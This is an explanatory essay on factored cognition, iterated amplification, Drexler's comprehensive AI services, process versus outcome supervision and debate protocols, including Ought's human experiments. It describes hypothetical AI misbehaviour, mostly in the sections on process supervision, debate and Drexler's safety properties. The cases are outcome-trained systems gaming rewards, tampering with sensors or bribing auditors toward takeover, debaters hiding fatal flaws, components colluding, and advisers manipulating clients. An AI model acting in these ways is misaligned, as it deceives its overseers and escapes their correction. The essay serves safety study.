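# Factored Cognition and Comprehensive AI Services, Tested by AI Systems Trained to Split Their Own Work

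## The two hopes and five questions to ask of a trained system

Factored cognition and comprehensive AI services are two proposals from the late 2010s for getting powerful AI out of many small, bounded pieces of work. Factored cognition means breaking a hard thinking task into many small, mostly independent ones, each done with little context. The nonprofit Ought introduced the term and explains it in a short primer, *Factored Cognition*. Eric Drexler proposed comprehensive AI services, or CAIS, in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In CAIS, general AI capability comes from many task-focused services rather than from one agent. Two hopes draw people to both ideas: that humans can read what such a system is doing, and that the system has no overall goal of its own.

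Both proposals expected people to design, or at least supervise, how work is split. Since late 2025, several developers have trained language models, the text-predicting networks behind chatbots, to split work themselves, often judging them only on whether the final result is good. It is not obvious which of the proposals' benefits carry over to these systems.

### A literature review in pieces

Ought's *The spectrum* (2022), an essay on how to supervise AI systems, uses a small literature review to work through whether iron supplements would help a particular person. The reviewer pins down the question (what kind of iron, for what benefit) and searches for candidate papers. For each paper, the reviewer then answers a few narrow questions: whether it addresses this question, whether it studied people like the one asking, whether it is a randomised trial or a meta-analysis of trials, and whether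 the risk of bias is tolerable. The reviewer discards papers that fail any of these checks and combines the rest into an answer, or, if none remain, loosens the question and searches again.

"Decomposition" here means both the split into subtasks and the rule for combining their results. Most subtasks need very little context. For example, someone judging whether a trial assigned its patients at random doesn't need the other forty papers, and a second person with the same paper can check the judgement in a few minutes.

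Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, took this way of working to its limit in a thought experiment he called HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH". A person answers a question with the help of a machine that answers each subquestion exactly as that person would with access to the same machine. This creates a tree of copies of one person. If each copy asks three subquestions and the tree goes ten levels below the top, it contains 1 + 3 + 9 + … + 3¹⁰ = 88,573 copies. The definition sets no limit on the depth, so nobody can run HCH, and it serves as an ideal for real systems to approximate.

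Iterated amplification is a way of approximating it. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) sets out the method and tries it on small problems. A person H receives a question, asks a model X a subquestion, reads the reply, asks another, and after a fixed number of rounds writes an answer. Amplify(X) is the team made up of H and several copies of X. The researchers then train X to produce the team's answers in one go. The improved X rejoins the team, which makes the team better, and the process repeats.

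At the start, X answers at random, and H can answer only questions that need no help. X learns to imitate H's answers. H can then answer slightly harder questions by passing the easy pieces to X, and X learns to imitate those answers too. To save H's time, a second model, H′, learns from the transcripts to imitate H's choice of subquestions and final answers, and X trains on the answers that H′ and X produce together.

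Christiano and colleagues ran this on five toy tasks, with a hand-written algorithm standing in for the person. In one task, X had to apply a permutation many times, and the algorithm split 2k applications into two rounds of k. X learned all five tasks nearly as fast as a model trained on the true answers. It consulted the algorithm between 6,000 and 24,000 times per task, whereas the ordinary method needed tens of millions of correct examples. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that these results don't show whether people can decompose interesting real-world tasks.

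Training doesn't preserve the decomposition, though. X learns from pairs of questions and answers, and Christiano and colleagues describe the hierarchy as "discarded as an artifact of training". An X trained this way on literature reviews would take in the iron question and output a verdict, using whatever internal process worked. The subquestions would exist only in the records of how its training data was produced. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a version in which, as a safeguard, the team that sets the targets also inspects the model at intervals during training.

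### Services, orchestrators and subagents

Drexler started from software engineering, where a service is a task that a system performs for a client, either a person or another program. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah's summary of Drexler's report, also titled *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), says that an AI service "delivers bounded results for some task using bounded resources in bounded time". Translation is the standard example, since the job ends when the translated text is delivered, however much history or chemistry the translator had to know. The Alignment Forum's glossary page *AI Services (CAIS)* contrasts this with an agent that carries out open-ended goals over an unbounded period.

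"Comprehensive" refers to the range of tasks. One of the services creates new services, so the collection can in principle take on any task.

A literature review along these lines would use separate services for searching, reading papers and synthesis, and something has to coordinate them. Drexler noted that coordinating other providers can itself be a service. In present-day systems, the orchestrator does this job. It is the model instance (one running copy of a model) that splits a task, hands out the parts and combines the results. A subagent is a model instance that receives one part and returns a result. It usually works in a fresh context, so it sees its own instructions and material but none of the orchestrator's earlier work.

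### Three claims that tend to travel together

Advocates of dividing up the work usually have three things in mind at once, and it pays to pull them apart.

The transparency claim is that a person can read and check each step. In Ought's account of factored cognition, the reasoning steps are explicit and people supervise them directly. In CAIS, by contrast, Drexler assumes that the inside of each service may stay opaque permanently, and he looks for visibility at the boundaries, in what information enters and leaves a service and which other services it calls.

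The safety claim is that no single service pursues the overall goal. As Shah reports the argument, a service optimised for a bounded task gains nothing from planning far ahead, so it has no reason to gather resources or resist shutdown, the subgoals that make open-ended agents worrying. This argument is about individual services. Shah also mentions that the system as a whole might start to behave like an agent, and Drexler lists the conditions for avoiding that as a matter for further study.

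The competitiveness claim is that the whole is as capable as an undivided system. Christiano and colleagues need much less than this during training, because X can learn from a team that does even slightly better than a single copy of X. They concede that solving pieces independently can be much less efficient than solving a problem whole. Shah doubts the claim for CAIS because systems trained end to end overtook structured ones in computer vision and language processing. Ought has strong reasons to believe otherwise, but it also says that end-to-end training can almost always do better on any single metric.

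Each claim can hold while the others fail. A group of subagents could exchange clear messages while carrying out a plan that nobody would approve. A service that reads iron trials could be harmless but very hard to understand. Strengthening one claim can also weaken another. Iterated amplification is the clearest example, because it gives up the readable tree in the finished model to make the model competitive.

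### Judging the steps or judging the result

Process supervision trains a system on whether each step is good in itself, while outcome reward trains it only on whether the final result is good. For the iron review, process supervision would have someone grade the search terms, the verdict on each trial and the synthesis, each on its merits. Under outcome reward, someone would score only the finished answer, and that score would train all the steps that produced it.

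Ought prefers process supervision for two reasons. First, some tasks have no usable outcome, and others, such as long-range forecasts, have one only after decades. Second, a strong enough system trained on an outcome measure will eventually find ways to game it.

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind compared process and outcome training on grade-school word problems. For outcome training, they had a language model write 96 solutions to each problem and trained it on the ones that reached the right number. For process training, they had it write 96 candidates for the next step, kept the one that a scoring model rated most likely to be correct so far, and continued from it. The scoring model had learned from human labels on individual steps.

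The source of supervision made little difference to the accuracy of final answers. The outcome-trained model got 16.6% wrong, compared with 14.8% for a model trained to imitate human-written solutions. Among solutions with correct answers, human raters found at least one bad step in 12.4% of the outcome-trained model's and 3.8% of those from the best process-based method. The ranges are wide. The 12.4% falls to 2.1% if both raters must object and rises to 22.8% if one objection is enough.

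When the same outcome training started from a model that had first imitated human solutions, the rate of bad steps was 3.7%, as low as with process training. The 12.4% rate came from a model that had seen only five worked examples. So outcome reward did little to produce good working, but it did not spoil good working that was already there, at least over a few rounds of training on school arithmetic.

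### When training chooses the split

Ought points out that splitting a task is one more subtask, which a system can do for itself as it works. This doesn't rule out process supervision, because a person could read a proposed plan for the iron review and judge whether it is sensible before anyone knows how the review turns out.

Reinforcement learning on the final result works differently. The model tries things, and training makes the choices that preceded a high reward more likely. In this setting researchers speak of the model as a policy, a rule that chooses the next action from what it has seen so far, and for an orchestrator the actions include writing subtasks and handing them out. In the simplest method, known as policy gradient, the update after one run is proportional to

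R × (∇ log π(a₁) + ∇ log π(a₂) + … + ∇ log π(aₙ)),

where π(aᵢ) is the probability that the policy gave to its i-th action, ∇ is the direction in which to adjust the network to make that action more likely, and R is the reward for the whole run. The same R multiplies every term. A muddled subtask in a run that ended well gets the same encouragement as a sharp one. Over many runs the averages sort out which subtasks tend to raise the score, but whether a subtask is a sensible piece of work, or one that a person could check, never enters the formula except through the score.

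WebGPT, an OpenAI system that answered questions by searching the web, is Ought's example of a halfway case, because it could learn whatever queries led to highly rated answers instead of copying the queries people write. In the iron review, if raters like confident answers, training might favour searches that turn up one-sided evidence, even though each search would still look ordinary.

MuZero, which plays Go and chess, is the extreme case. One of its components looks like a model of the game's dynamics, but because training adjusts all the components together to maximise reward, that component need not represent the game in a way a person could interpret. Ought predicted the same for decompositions generally: if a system starts with a meaningful split and training then optimises the whole for one metric, soon nobody can interpret the parts in isolation. The prediction drew on systems whose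 parts exchange vectors of numbers. Subtasks in plain English may remain easier to interpret, because a subagent that learned from human text has to be able to follow them.

Ought also places CAIS in between, since its services have clear roles but each one trains on its own outcomes. Reinforcement learning inside a service therefore fits Drexler's picture. A system departs from that picture when its services are trained together on the reward for the whole job, and that reward shapes how they divide the work.

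### The five questions

Trained systems differ a good deal in how much they leave to training, even though "the model decomposes the task" can describe nearly all of them. Five questions show these differences.

1. Who chose the split? A designer may have fixed it in advance, or a person may choose it case by case. A model may imitate such a person, as H′ does in iterated amplification. Or the split may be whatever training on results happened to favour, in which case no human judgement stands behind it.

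2. What may each part see and do? Drexler's observation that a component cannot pass on information it does not have is one of the few guarantees available here. A subagent that sees one iron trial and nothing else cannot slant its report towards the conclusion the orchestrator is after. Give it the draft answer, or a web browser and a channel to the other subagents, and that guarantee is gone.

3. Can a person check a part on its own? "Did this trial assign patients at random?" passes easily. "Collect what we need for the next stage" does not, because only the rest of the run gives it a meaning. Checking is also harder than it sounds. Uesato and colleagues gave their annotators the reference solution to each school problem, and still threw out about 20% of the labels because annotators disagreed too often or the problem was ambiguous.

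4. What does training reward each part for? A paper-reading subagent may earn its reward for an accurate report, or for the success of the finished review. In the second case training favours whatever report helps the review score well, accurate or not, and the part has begun to serve the overall goal that the safety claim says it lacks.

5. Do the parts share one set of weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that fix how a network behaves? In iterated amplification they do by design, since the helpers are all copies of X. CAIS suggested something else. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* argues that the report gave the impression of a new model trained from scratch for every task, and overlooked foundation models, the large general networks that developers now adapt to many uses. Drexler's own look back at *Reframing Superintelligence* after four years grants that language models went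 far from anything he had anticipated, though he thinks the abstract model still fits. Sharing matters for two reasons. A checker with the same weights as the worker is likely to have the same blind spots, and training in any one role changes the network in all of them. A fresh context hides the orchestrator's notes from the subagent that reads the iron trial, but if the same network has also learned to play the orchestrator, it may guess fairly well what they contain.

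## Ought's experiments with people who each saw one piece

Ought tested factored cognition with people before language models could do much of this work. Someone who has read only one paragraph of a task can't guess the rest the way a copy of the orchestrator might, so experiments with people are a fairly clean test of the competitiveness claim that divided work can match undivided work.

In late 2018 Ought ran seven one-hour online sessions with Mosaic, a web app it had built for the purpose. Each session had 7 to 10 participants from OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and similar organisations. In all but one session they worked on reading comprehension questions from the SAT, the American college entrance exam. A participant saw one question or subquestion at a time, usually for 90 seconds, and could answer it or split it further for other people. Ought (2018) reported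 that questions that take one person 5 to 10 minutes took at least one to two hours this way, so the groups finished only a few. Ought was still confident that the same people could learn to solve such questions reliably with more practice and more time. It also decided that a time limit was the wrong constraint, because 90 seconds made people frantic. It thought a cap on the number of characters going in and out of each piece would keep the pieces small without the panic.

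### Ten minutes each on a programming problem

Between September and November 2018, Ought also ran an experiment with much looser rules, which Goldhaber and Evans (2020) describe in *Solving Math Problems by Relay*. The tasks came from Project Euler, a website of puzzles that need some mathematics and a working program. A simple example is to count the ways to write one hundred as a sum of at least two positive integers. The first player got the puzzle, a shared document for notes and a code editor. After ten minutes, a new player who had seen none of the earlier work took over the notes and code, and the handovers continued every ten minutes until someone computed the right answer.

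103 programmers volunteered. They started 40 problems, put in 48 hours altogether and solved four, a success rate of 10%.

This result is not as bad as it sounds. Goldhaber and Evans estimate that one of their players working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per problem. The 48 hours spent on 40 problems average 72 minutes each, so many problems may have gone unsolved because they got no more time than a single person would have used. Fifteen of the problems had chains of five people or fewer. The players were also mostly new to the game, and not all of them could have solved these puzzles alone. Goldhaber and Evans conclude only that relay with inexperienced players is "probably" less efficient than ordinary work.

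The individual failures are more informative than the rate. The longest chain, on a problem called Pandigital Step Numbers, had 41 players. They made real progress, but one line of the code set a digit wrongly, and the bug was still there when the last player finished. Finding it required understanding both the problem and the program, and ten minutes wasn't long enough for that. A player who later commented on the experiment remembered opening ten-page documents with no clear next step and spending the whole turn reading. The same player got furthest when an earlier participant had left a self-contained task that someone could do without knowing its purpose, such as writing a fast test for whether a number is prime.

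So the relay worked best when somebody had already done the splitting well, and the game gave nobody the time to do it.

### From doing the work to checking it

In March 2019 Ought switched from asking participants to produce answers in pieces to asking them to check answers in pieces. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) gives several reasons. Splitting up the work of answering any interesting question took enormous trees. There is little point in rebuilding answers from fragments if experts, or models trained end to end, can already give good ones, and checking an answer is often easier than finding it (the standard example is a filled-in Sudoku). A procedure for comparing two answers can also serve as a reward for training a model, because it measures how bad an attempt is, while a worked example only shows the model what to do.

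In the new experiments, a judge had to decide what the writer of an album review thought of the album. The judge could read at most 650 characters, too few for the whole review. Two experts had read all of it, and each proposed an answer. One was honest, and the other tried to get the judge to accept a plausible wrong answer. The judge could ask the experts up to six questions, and the experts could not lie about what was in the text or where. Whenever the experts disagreed about the answer to one of these questions, a different judge had to settle it under the same rules.

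Ought wrote in October 2019 that it hadn't yet shown that this worked reliably. It had hoped that people playing to win would develop good strategies, but they mostly exploited the rules of the game or the quirks of album reviews. Careless mistakes let the dishonest expert win. The trees of subquestions were also still too big. In an extreme case, 22 people worked through 195 assignments on 42 subquestions for over two months without reaching a verdict on the top-level question. To fix this, Ought had the two experts agree on a single branch to explore and concede the rest.

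### Film reviews, one step at a time

Ought (2020) published the last and most carefully measured of these experiments as *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that the expert considered at least 90% likely to be true or at least 90% likely to be false. The expert then built an argument for the claim, whether or not it was true, from subclaims and short quotations that supported them. A second expert added quotations meant to undermine each step.

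Each judge saw one step of an argument, such as a subclaim with its quotations, but not the review itself. The judge then said how likely the subclaim was to be true. For the top step, a judge saw the main claim and its subclaims and had to assume the subclaims were true. At least four people judged every step, and an argument passed only if all its steps passed.

Ought analysed 2,722 judgements of 49 arguments, 24 for true claims and 25 for false ones. It tested each argument at three depths. At depth 0 the judges saw only the claim, and they did no better than chance. At depth 1 they also saw quotations. Depth 2 added subclaims between the claim and the quotations, which made about four steps per argument.

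| | Claim only | Claim and quotations | Claim, subclaims and quotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of accepted claims that were true | 100% (two claims) | 82% | 91% |
| Share of true claims accepted | 8% | 36% | 42% |
| Overall accuracy | 55% | 65% | 69% |

At depth 2 the judges caught 24 of the 25 false claims but rejected 14 of the 24 true ones. These are the best figures Ought could get by choosing the pass mark and the rule for combining judges after seeing the data. The best rule at depth 2 relied on roughly the most sceptical judge of each step, and failed the step if that judge gave it less than a 23% chance of being right. Under a less extreme rule, which failed a step when the 25th percentile of its judgements was below 50%, the judges accepted 9 false claims and rejected 12 true ones.

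The results changed this much because the judges disagreed so widely about the same step. The judges also tended to believe what they read, giving most steps an average above 50% even where the expert had written something false. The experiment doesn't show that the extra layer of subclaims helped either. Depth 2 was not clearly better than depth 1, even though the depth-2 judges who assessed main claims had the advantage of seeing somewhat more text.

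The mistakes had recognisable causes. One false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotations called the activists "rich kids" and "brats", which fits teenagers well enough. The reviewer meant immature people in their twenties, but the evidence for that was scattered (one character was a college graduate, for example) and no short quotation contained enough of it. Ought put the general problem in terms of probabilities. Let S be the claim, q the quotation and t the whole text. In many of the arguments for false claims,

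P(S | q) > 0.6, but P(S | q, t) < 0.1.

A judge who sees only q and answers 60% has done nothing wrong. The error comes from the cut.

Judges also overlooked missing evidence, and did so in eight of the nine false claims that got through under the 25th-percentile rule. In another false argument, four subclaims about a film banned in China seemed to support the claim that the reviewer was glad to see the film's political statement reach the world. In fact, the reviewer was glad about its artistic take on history. No judge had to accept anything absurd, and the second expert could not point to the gap, because quoting one part of the review cannot show that something is missing from the rest.

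The arguments were short, and Ought's own staff wrote the claims, chose ones that suited a two-level tree, and knew what the experiment was for. The person who chose each split had also read the whole review. The result is therefore limited evidence for factored cognition. It shows only that people with little context can catch some bad arguments when someone with full context has split them up. Ought moved on to Elicit, a research assistant in which language models do the small pieces of work.

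### The case for supervising steps anyway

Two years after these mixed results, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun wrote Ought's 2022 essay with the iron review. They base their case for process supervision more on what they expect from the alternative than on evidence that process supervision works.

Stuhlmüller and Byun start from the fact that nobody can write down an objective like "cause no side effects that we would dislike if we understood them". Training has to use a measurable stand-in, which does not fully separate good results from results that only look good. This matters little while a system is weak, because doing the job is the easiest way to score well. A much stronger system may find it easier to tamper with the sensors, or corrupt the institutions, that produce the score. They think that if this is easier, systems trained on outcomes will eventually do it, and that this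 could end in a takeover by AI.

If a system that advises a company is trained on outcomes, it learns to make whatever decisions turned out to raise returns. If it is trained on process, it learns to propose decisions that a supervisor, using AI tools to help analyse them, finds sensible beforehand. If bribing the auditor would raise returns, only outcome-based training would reward the system for discovering that. Stuhlmüller and Byun also expect small components to be safer individually, since a part with little computing power and memory is less able to hide extensive knowledge from its overseers. MONA, a training method described in later sections, borrows from process-based training the idea of never rewarding a step for its later results.

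Stuhlmüller and Byun are less sure that process supervision would last. In principle, a system could preserve it by having one part reject another part's proposals when they would improve the overall score but make a component's purpose less clear. A reader of the essay asked why anyone running such a system would keep that rule when dropping it would improve results. Another reader replied that systems tuned to a score can fail badly in unfamiliar conditions, which operators have their own reasons to avoid. Operators therefore have some commercial reason to keep the rule, but it seems unlikely to outweigh the pressure to drop it. Stuhlmüller and Byun describe the conditions under which a process-based system stays that way as narrow.

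A more basic difficulty is that supervising steps protects against gaming only as far as the supervisors can tell good steps from bad ones. In the film review experiments, Ought's judges often couldn't, even though the reviews were one page long and nobody was training a model to fool them.

### Does somebody have to understand the whole?

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that the difficulty came from the problems themselves rather than the experimental setup. Some work divides very well, as assembly lines and competitive markets show. But for factored cognition to work as an alignment strategy, nearly every hard problem must divide, and so must their subproblems at every level. One piece that people can't split is enough to ruin the result. Wentworth cited the relay experiment and the record of large bureaucracies as evidence that most hard problems don't divide as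 easily as assembly-line work.

An engineer who joined the discussion explained why. Ten people can design a better device than any one of them could, but in the engineer's experience they do it by constantly explaining things to each other until they largely share the same understanding of the task. The best fix for a problem with a laser may be to change an algorithm, and the best fix for a problem with a chip may be to notice that the customer needs something different. One person has to know both facts to find such a solution. If the ten people were replaced with a hundred who each spent a tenth of the time, the project would collapse.

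Rohin Shah replied that a tree of AI copies would differ from a bureaucracy in important ways. The copies would be trained only to do the task. Because they would all be the same model, there would be less office politics, and working out an elaborate way of cooperating would take no more effort for a thousand copies than for ten. And 100 rounds of iterated amplification with two subquestions per copy approximate a tree of 2¹⁰⁰ copies, about 10³⁰, which could use strategies that no human organisation could. Shah also hadn't expected the relay to go well. Before anyone played, he predicted that one of the harder puzzles would take more than 50 times as long as it would take him alone, or some 1,500 players at ten minutes each.

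Wentworth accepted the point about cooperation but thought that, if so much depended on it, people should be testing it. He was not persuaded by the rest, because start-ups of twenty people who all want the same thing still have many coordination problems, and organisations usually get worse as they grow. He also described a failure that could happen without bad intentions. A copy far down the tree might ignore its question and report instead that the person at the top urgently needs to know X. If the argument for X is catchy, each copy above passes it on, whether or not it is true. A bigger tree produces more such messages, so the catchiest is selected from a larger pool.

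The evidence from people supports Wentworth. Ought's experiments came nowhere near showing that hard problems can be divided among people who lack the context, and in the film reviews a person who had read everything made the cuts. It is less clear how far this applies to language models. A model given one fragment already has a great deal of information about lasers, algorithms and customers, and it can process a ten-page document in far less than ten minutes. Shah's reply is about copies of such a model, and experiments with people could not test it.

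### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

Wentworth's objection concerns capability. Research on debate led to a separate objection about checking. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training two AI systems to argue about a question in short statements, while a human judges which gave the most true and useful information. In the recursive form, one debater splits its answer into subclaims and the other picks the one it thinks is false. They repeat this with the chosen subclaim until they reach one small enough for the judge to check.

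Barnes and Christiano (2020), in *Debate update*, tried this with human debaters and judges. They fixed several weaknesses in the rules but then found one they could not fix. A dishonest debater can often build what Barnes and Christiano call an obfuscated argument, which contains a fatal error that is very hard to locate. Both debaters may know there is an error somewhere, but the honest one has to say where.

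Suppose an argument has 100 steps, all of which have to hold, and exactly one is wrong. If nobody can tell which, each step has a 99% chance of being right, even though the argument as a whole is certainly wrong. A judge who looks at the steps one by one will pass nearly all of them, and an honest opponent who can challenge only one will usually pick a sound one and lose. More careful judges would not help, since 99% is the right level of confidence in each step.

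*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes who has to find the flaw. A prover, Alice, splits the claim into subclaims, and an estimator, Bob, gives each one a probability. Alice must then pick one probability and say whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim. If neither of them can find the flaw, Bob wins. In the 100-step case, Bob gives every step a probability of 99%, and Alice has no grounds to dispute any of them.

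They prove that this game is complete and sound. Completeness means that an honest prover can win against any estimator if she has a stable split into subproblems that she can solve. Soundness means that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover, even one who obfuscates, with computing effort comparable to hers. Soundness would mean little without this limit on effort, since an estimator with unlimited computing power could find the error.

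A split is stable if small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims don't change the verdict on the main claim. The 100-step argument isn't stable. Even if all 100 steps are correct, Bob may write 99% beside each, and an honest Alice can do little about it because 99% and 100% are so close. The protocol can't distinguish her from the liar, so it rejects both arguments. An argument for a piece of software is more stable if it rests on many overlapping tests, because the conclusion survives some doubt about any one of them. The protocol rejects some true claims because the prover can't find a stable split for them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues regard this as erring on the side of safety, and point out that people should be suspicious anyway of conclusions that depend on the exact values of many rough judgements.

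The first preprint had an error in its main theorem. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed it, and they are now co-authors. In the corrected version, dated July 2026, the definition of stability limits changes in the probability of each subclaim by itself, rather than its probability conditional on other subclaims, as in the first version.

The theorems assume players who respond nearly as well as they can, and it's an open question whether training produces such players. They also treat human judgement at the bottom of the tree as the ground truth, but that is where Ought's judges disagreed about film reviews. Still, unlike Ought's experiments, the protocol rewards the prover for finding a split that stands up to checking, so nobody has to design one by hand.

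### Throwing the tree away

The worry about folding a tree of subquestions into a single policy predates trained orchestrators. In a 2018 talk, Stuhlmüller explained factored cognition as a source of training data for iterated amplification. A reader of the transcript on the forum LessWrong thought the plan was circular. As the reader understood it, reasoning was to be written out in small steps because top-level questions and answers are a poor way to teach a model good reasoning, yet the final model learns only from those questions and answers. The reader asked why a few experts shouldn't instead answer the questions in the ordinary way, which would be much cheaper.

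The forum reply pointed to a July 2019 post by Christiano. He wrote that machine learning trains systems to optimise something measurable, and that at best the result behaves like an expert with an incentive to score well on that measure. It is hard to find a measure that rewards the expert for telling what it knows when no judge knows as much, and decomposition is meant to supply one. A few experts are enough for questions they can answer. Questions beyond their ability need another source of trustworthy targets or rewards, and a tree of small checkable steps might provide them, even if nobody keeps the tree afterwards.

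This answers the reader's question about cost, but it does not restore the transparency that people wanted from small steps. Christiano also explicitly set aside the case where training produces a model with its own aims. Stuhlmüller had already said in his talk that imitation alone would not be enough and that the overseers would need tools for looking inside the new model.

Christiano's answer also depends on where the training targets come from. In iterated amplification, people's judgement about how to reason has shaped every answer the model learned from. An orchestrator trained on final results still writes out subtasks that people can read, but human judgement about how to reason need not have shaped the way it splits the work or the score used to train it.

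## Drexler's case for bounded AI services

Drexler started from how AI gets built, whereas Ought started from how people could divide questions. He wrote *Reframing Superintelligence* as a series of shared documents between late 2016 and late 2018, largely in response to discussions among AI safety researchers. A common assumption in those discussions was that advanced AI would be a single agent that improves itself until it far exceeds human ability and then pursues its goals in the world. Drexler thought such an agent was possible and dangerous, but that people could get the same abilities without building one.

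### AI research as a set of tasks

In 1966 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at designing machines would design still better ones, leading to an "intelligence explosion". Drexler accepts that feedback loop. If AI gradually becomes able to do every human task, it will come to do the parts of AI research that people still do, and each advance will speed up the next.

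That conclusion follows easily because the first step already covers AI research. Drexler's more distinctive claim is that the parts of that research can stay separate. Inventing training algorithms, building benchmarks, searching for network designs and designing chips are loosely connected jobs, and none requires competence at everything. By 2017, programs could already search for better network designs and learning algorithms, although people still had to define the search space. More automation of this kind could make progress very fast without any one system improving itself, much as today's research community advances the field without being a single mind.

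Drexler also argues that developers would have a system that is good at building AI before they had one that could take over. In the usual takeover story, a system becomes good at improving AI first, and only later at modelling the world and planning to seize control. Developers could use the earlier system for ordinary development work, with tests between the steps, and would gain little by putting the whole process inside one opaque system. This process may still produce agents, but it isn't driven by them.

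People count as generally intelligent largely because they can learn to do new things. Drexler assigns this ability to development services rather than to each individual system. When a client wants something that no existing service offers, development services interpret the request, propose a design, then build, test and later upgrade the new service. A finished translation service, for example, doesn't need to know how to build translators. The development services were themselves built by other services, a regress that Drexler calls "loopy, not infinite".

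A large pool of services also needs a way to find the right one. Drexler suggests representing tasks and services as points in one high-dimensional space and sending each request to a nearby service. If no service is close enough, the request goes to a slower service that trains a new one, and if that isn't enough, to a still slower one that does the necessary research. Much of the coordination is lookup, a far smaller job than an orchestrator's.

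Drexler applies the idea to an example from *The Value Learning Problem*, a paper by the alignment researcher Nate Soares that opens with a superintelligent system told to cure cancer. An early draft lists behaviours that the instruction would not rule out, including kidnapping test subjects and "stealing resources, proliferating robotic laboratories at the expense of the biosphere". Drexler answers that nobody would organise cancer research as one task. Different people develop laboratory techniques, run experiments, model cells, choose between proposals and treat patients, and regulators and reviewers intervene at many points. Different systems could automate these jobs, and people would still approve clinical trials because the law requires it.

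### The safety properties and their premises

Drexler derives several safety properties from this arrangement. Each depends on a different premise, and a system can satisfy one premise while violating another.

The claim that a service has no reason to gather resources or resist shutdown depends on its task being bounded in scope and duration. A task can sound modest and still be unbounded. Drexler recalls Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, remarking that the goal of playing the best possible game of chess could be served by converting all accessible resources into chess-playing machinery. A chess program is bounded by a fixed number of processors, a clock, and a job that ends with the game.

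Drexler also thinks that stronger optimisation makes AI systems less dangerous when their tasks are bounded, though many people fear the reverse. A racing car can't carry a load of passengers, because its designers removed everything that didn't make it faster. Similarly, if a training objective penalises the use of computing power and unwanted side effects, stronger optimisation removes more of the planning unrelated to the task. Well-optimised components, he writes, "will have no spare time to daydream about world domination". The argument doesn't apply to a reward that depends only on the quality of the final answer, because such a reward includes neither penalty.

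Drexler's case for monitoring what passes in and out of opaque components also applies to orchestrators. Training with access to an efficient outside tool puts little pressure on a system to develop the same ability internally, so people can see when the system uses that ability. For example, a system that organises food production would normally call services for preparing and delivering food. Calls to services for synthesising neurotoxins should raise an alarm, even if nobody could read the system's internal state.

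Drexler also argues that even components that might try to deceive people would find it hard to collude. Collusion is harder when there are many participants, when one defector can spoil it, when the participants differ in history and aims, and when each makes a single decision without seeing most of what the others do. Developers who want reliable answers would create several of these conditions anyway, by using varied proposers and critics and giving each only the information its problem requires. Drexler adds that a fixed function can't negotiate. That assumption was safer for the components of 2019 than for language models, whose weights stay fixed after training but whose behaviour can still change in response to their input. For language models, the argument has to assume that they lack shared memory and have few ways to send each other messages.

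The last property concerns advice. Suppose an adviser sends a message m recommending an action a. Let u(a) be the expected value of the outcome if the client takes the action, p(a, m) the probability that the client takes it after reading the message, and zero the value of doing nothing. An adviser trained on results learns to maximise

p(a, m) × u(a),

and can raise its score by making the message more persuasive, for example by playing down the risks. Drexler would train the adviser on u(a) alone. The message then drops out of the calculation, and the adviser gains nothing by manipulating the client. In the iron review, a subagent that shares in the reward for the finished review is in the position of the first adviser, with the orchestrator as its client.

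Drexler acknowledges that this approach can easily fail. He writes that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents, and he expects services to interact in unintended and harmful ways fairly routinely. In his most unpleasant example, a system driven by reinforcement learning can read and write on the internet, and its objective is to maximise the money flowing into certain accounts. It could bet against a company's shares and then manipulate the news or crash a power grid, and it might use many well-behaved services to do so.

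### Would one trained agent do better?

Gwern Branwen, who writes about AI, and the AI researcher Richard Ngo have objected that a single trained agent may outcompete a set of assembled services. If they are right, developers will abandon the services model however safe it is.

Drexler replied in *Reframing Superintelligence* that nobody knew what it would mean to train one system end to end on conversation, driving and AI research. Skills were hard to transfer even between similar video games. He also argued that systems learn many skills better outside the job that needs them. A driving system trained only on roads would rarely see a child run after a ball, which is common on playgrounds. The system would do better to draw on a separate component that had learned about children in a wider range of settings.

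This part of the case is much weaker now. Training on enormous amounts of text let developers build one network with a very wide range of skills. The playground example now supports the other side, since a network that knows about both roads and playgrounds is a general one. By 2023 Drexler had accepted that language models put broad abilities into a single system. He thought this significantly weakened, but did not quite defeat, his claim that a general agent would be more complicated to build than a collection of services. He also thought that general agents were easier to achieve than he had supposed, and that developers would probably build them. He had largely held this last view in 2019, when he expected people to build such agents unless someone actively prevented it, because so many want to.

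A network can be general without being a single agent. The same weights can translate a letter in one call and fix a program in the next, with no memory of the letter and no aim that covers both. To show that agents outperform services, Branwen and Ngo also need to show that training one system on the results of long jobs works better than joining components by a procedure that people designed. The history of computer vision that Shah cited against CAIS makes this plausible, but doesn't settle it for jobs that combine many kinds of work.

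Drexler also argued that people can keep the important decisions without losing much to competitors. He expected them to hand over decisions that are too fast for humans, such as those in missile defence and financial trading. Strategic decisions are slower, and an AI system that can make excellent decisions can equally well suggest excellent options for a person to choose from. But orchestration is more like trading than strategy, because an orchestrator may make hundreds of small choices about what to delegate during a single job, and requiring a person to approve each one would remove most of the benefit. By Drexler's own reasoning, we should expect people to hand orchestration over to AI, even if they still choose which jobs to start.

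### Could one service need general intelligence?

Another objection, from Soares, is that one of the services may need so much general intelligence that making it safe is as hard as the original alignment problem. For example, a client might ask for a technology that nobody knows how to build. If the service that designs it has to understand the world, plan far ahead and work around unexpected obstacles, calling it a service does little to solve that problem.

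Drexler chose design engineering as a test case because it closely resembles the situation people worry about. A useful design system has to model the world, make plans and talk to people. He splits the work into layers. One system talks to the client and turns the conversation into a rough concept, and another turns the concept into a formal specification. A third repeatedly generates, simulates and scores candidate designs. Useful results go into a shared library, and designs that pass further checks go to people who may decide to build them. Human engineers already organise design roughly this way. No layer has the job of improving itself or of bringing about some state of the world.

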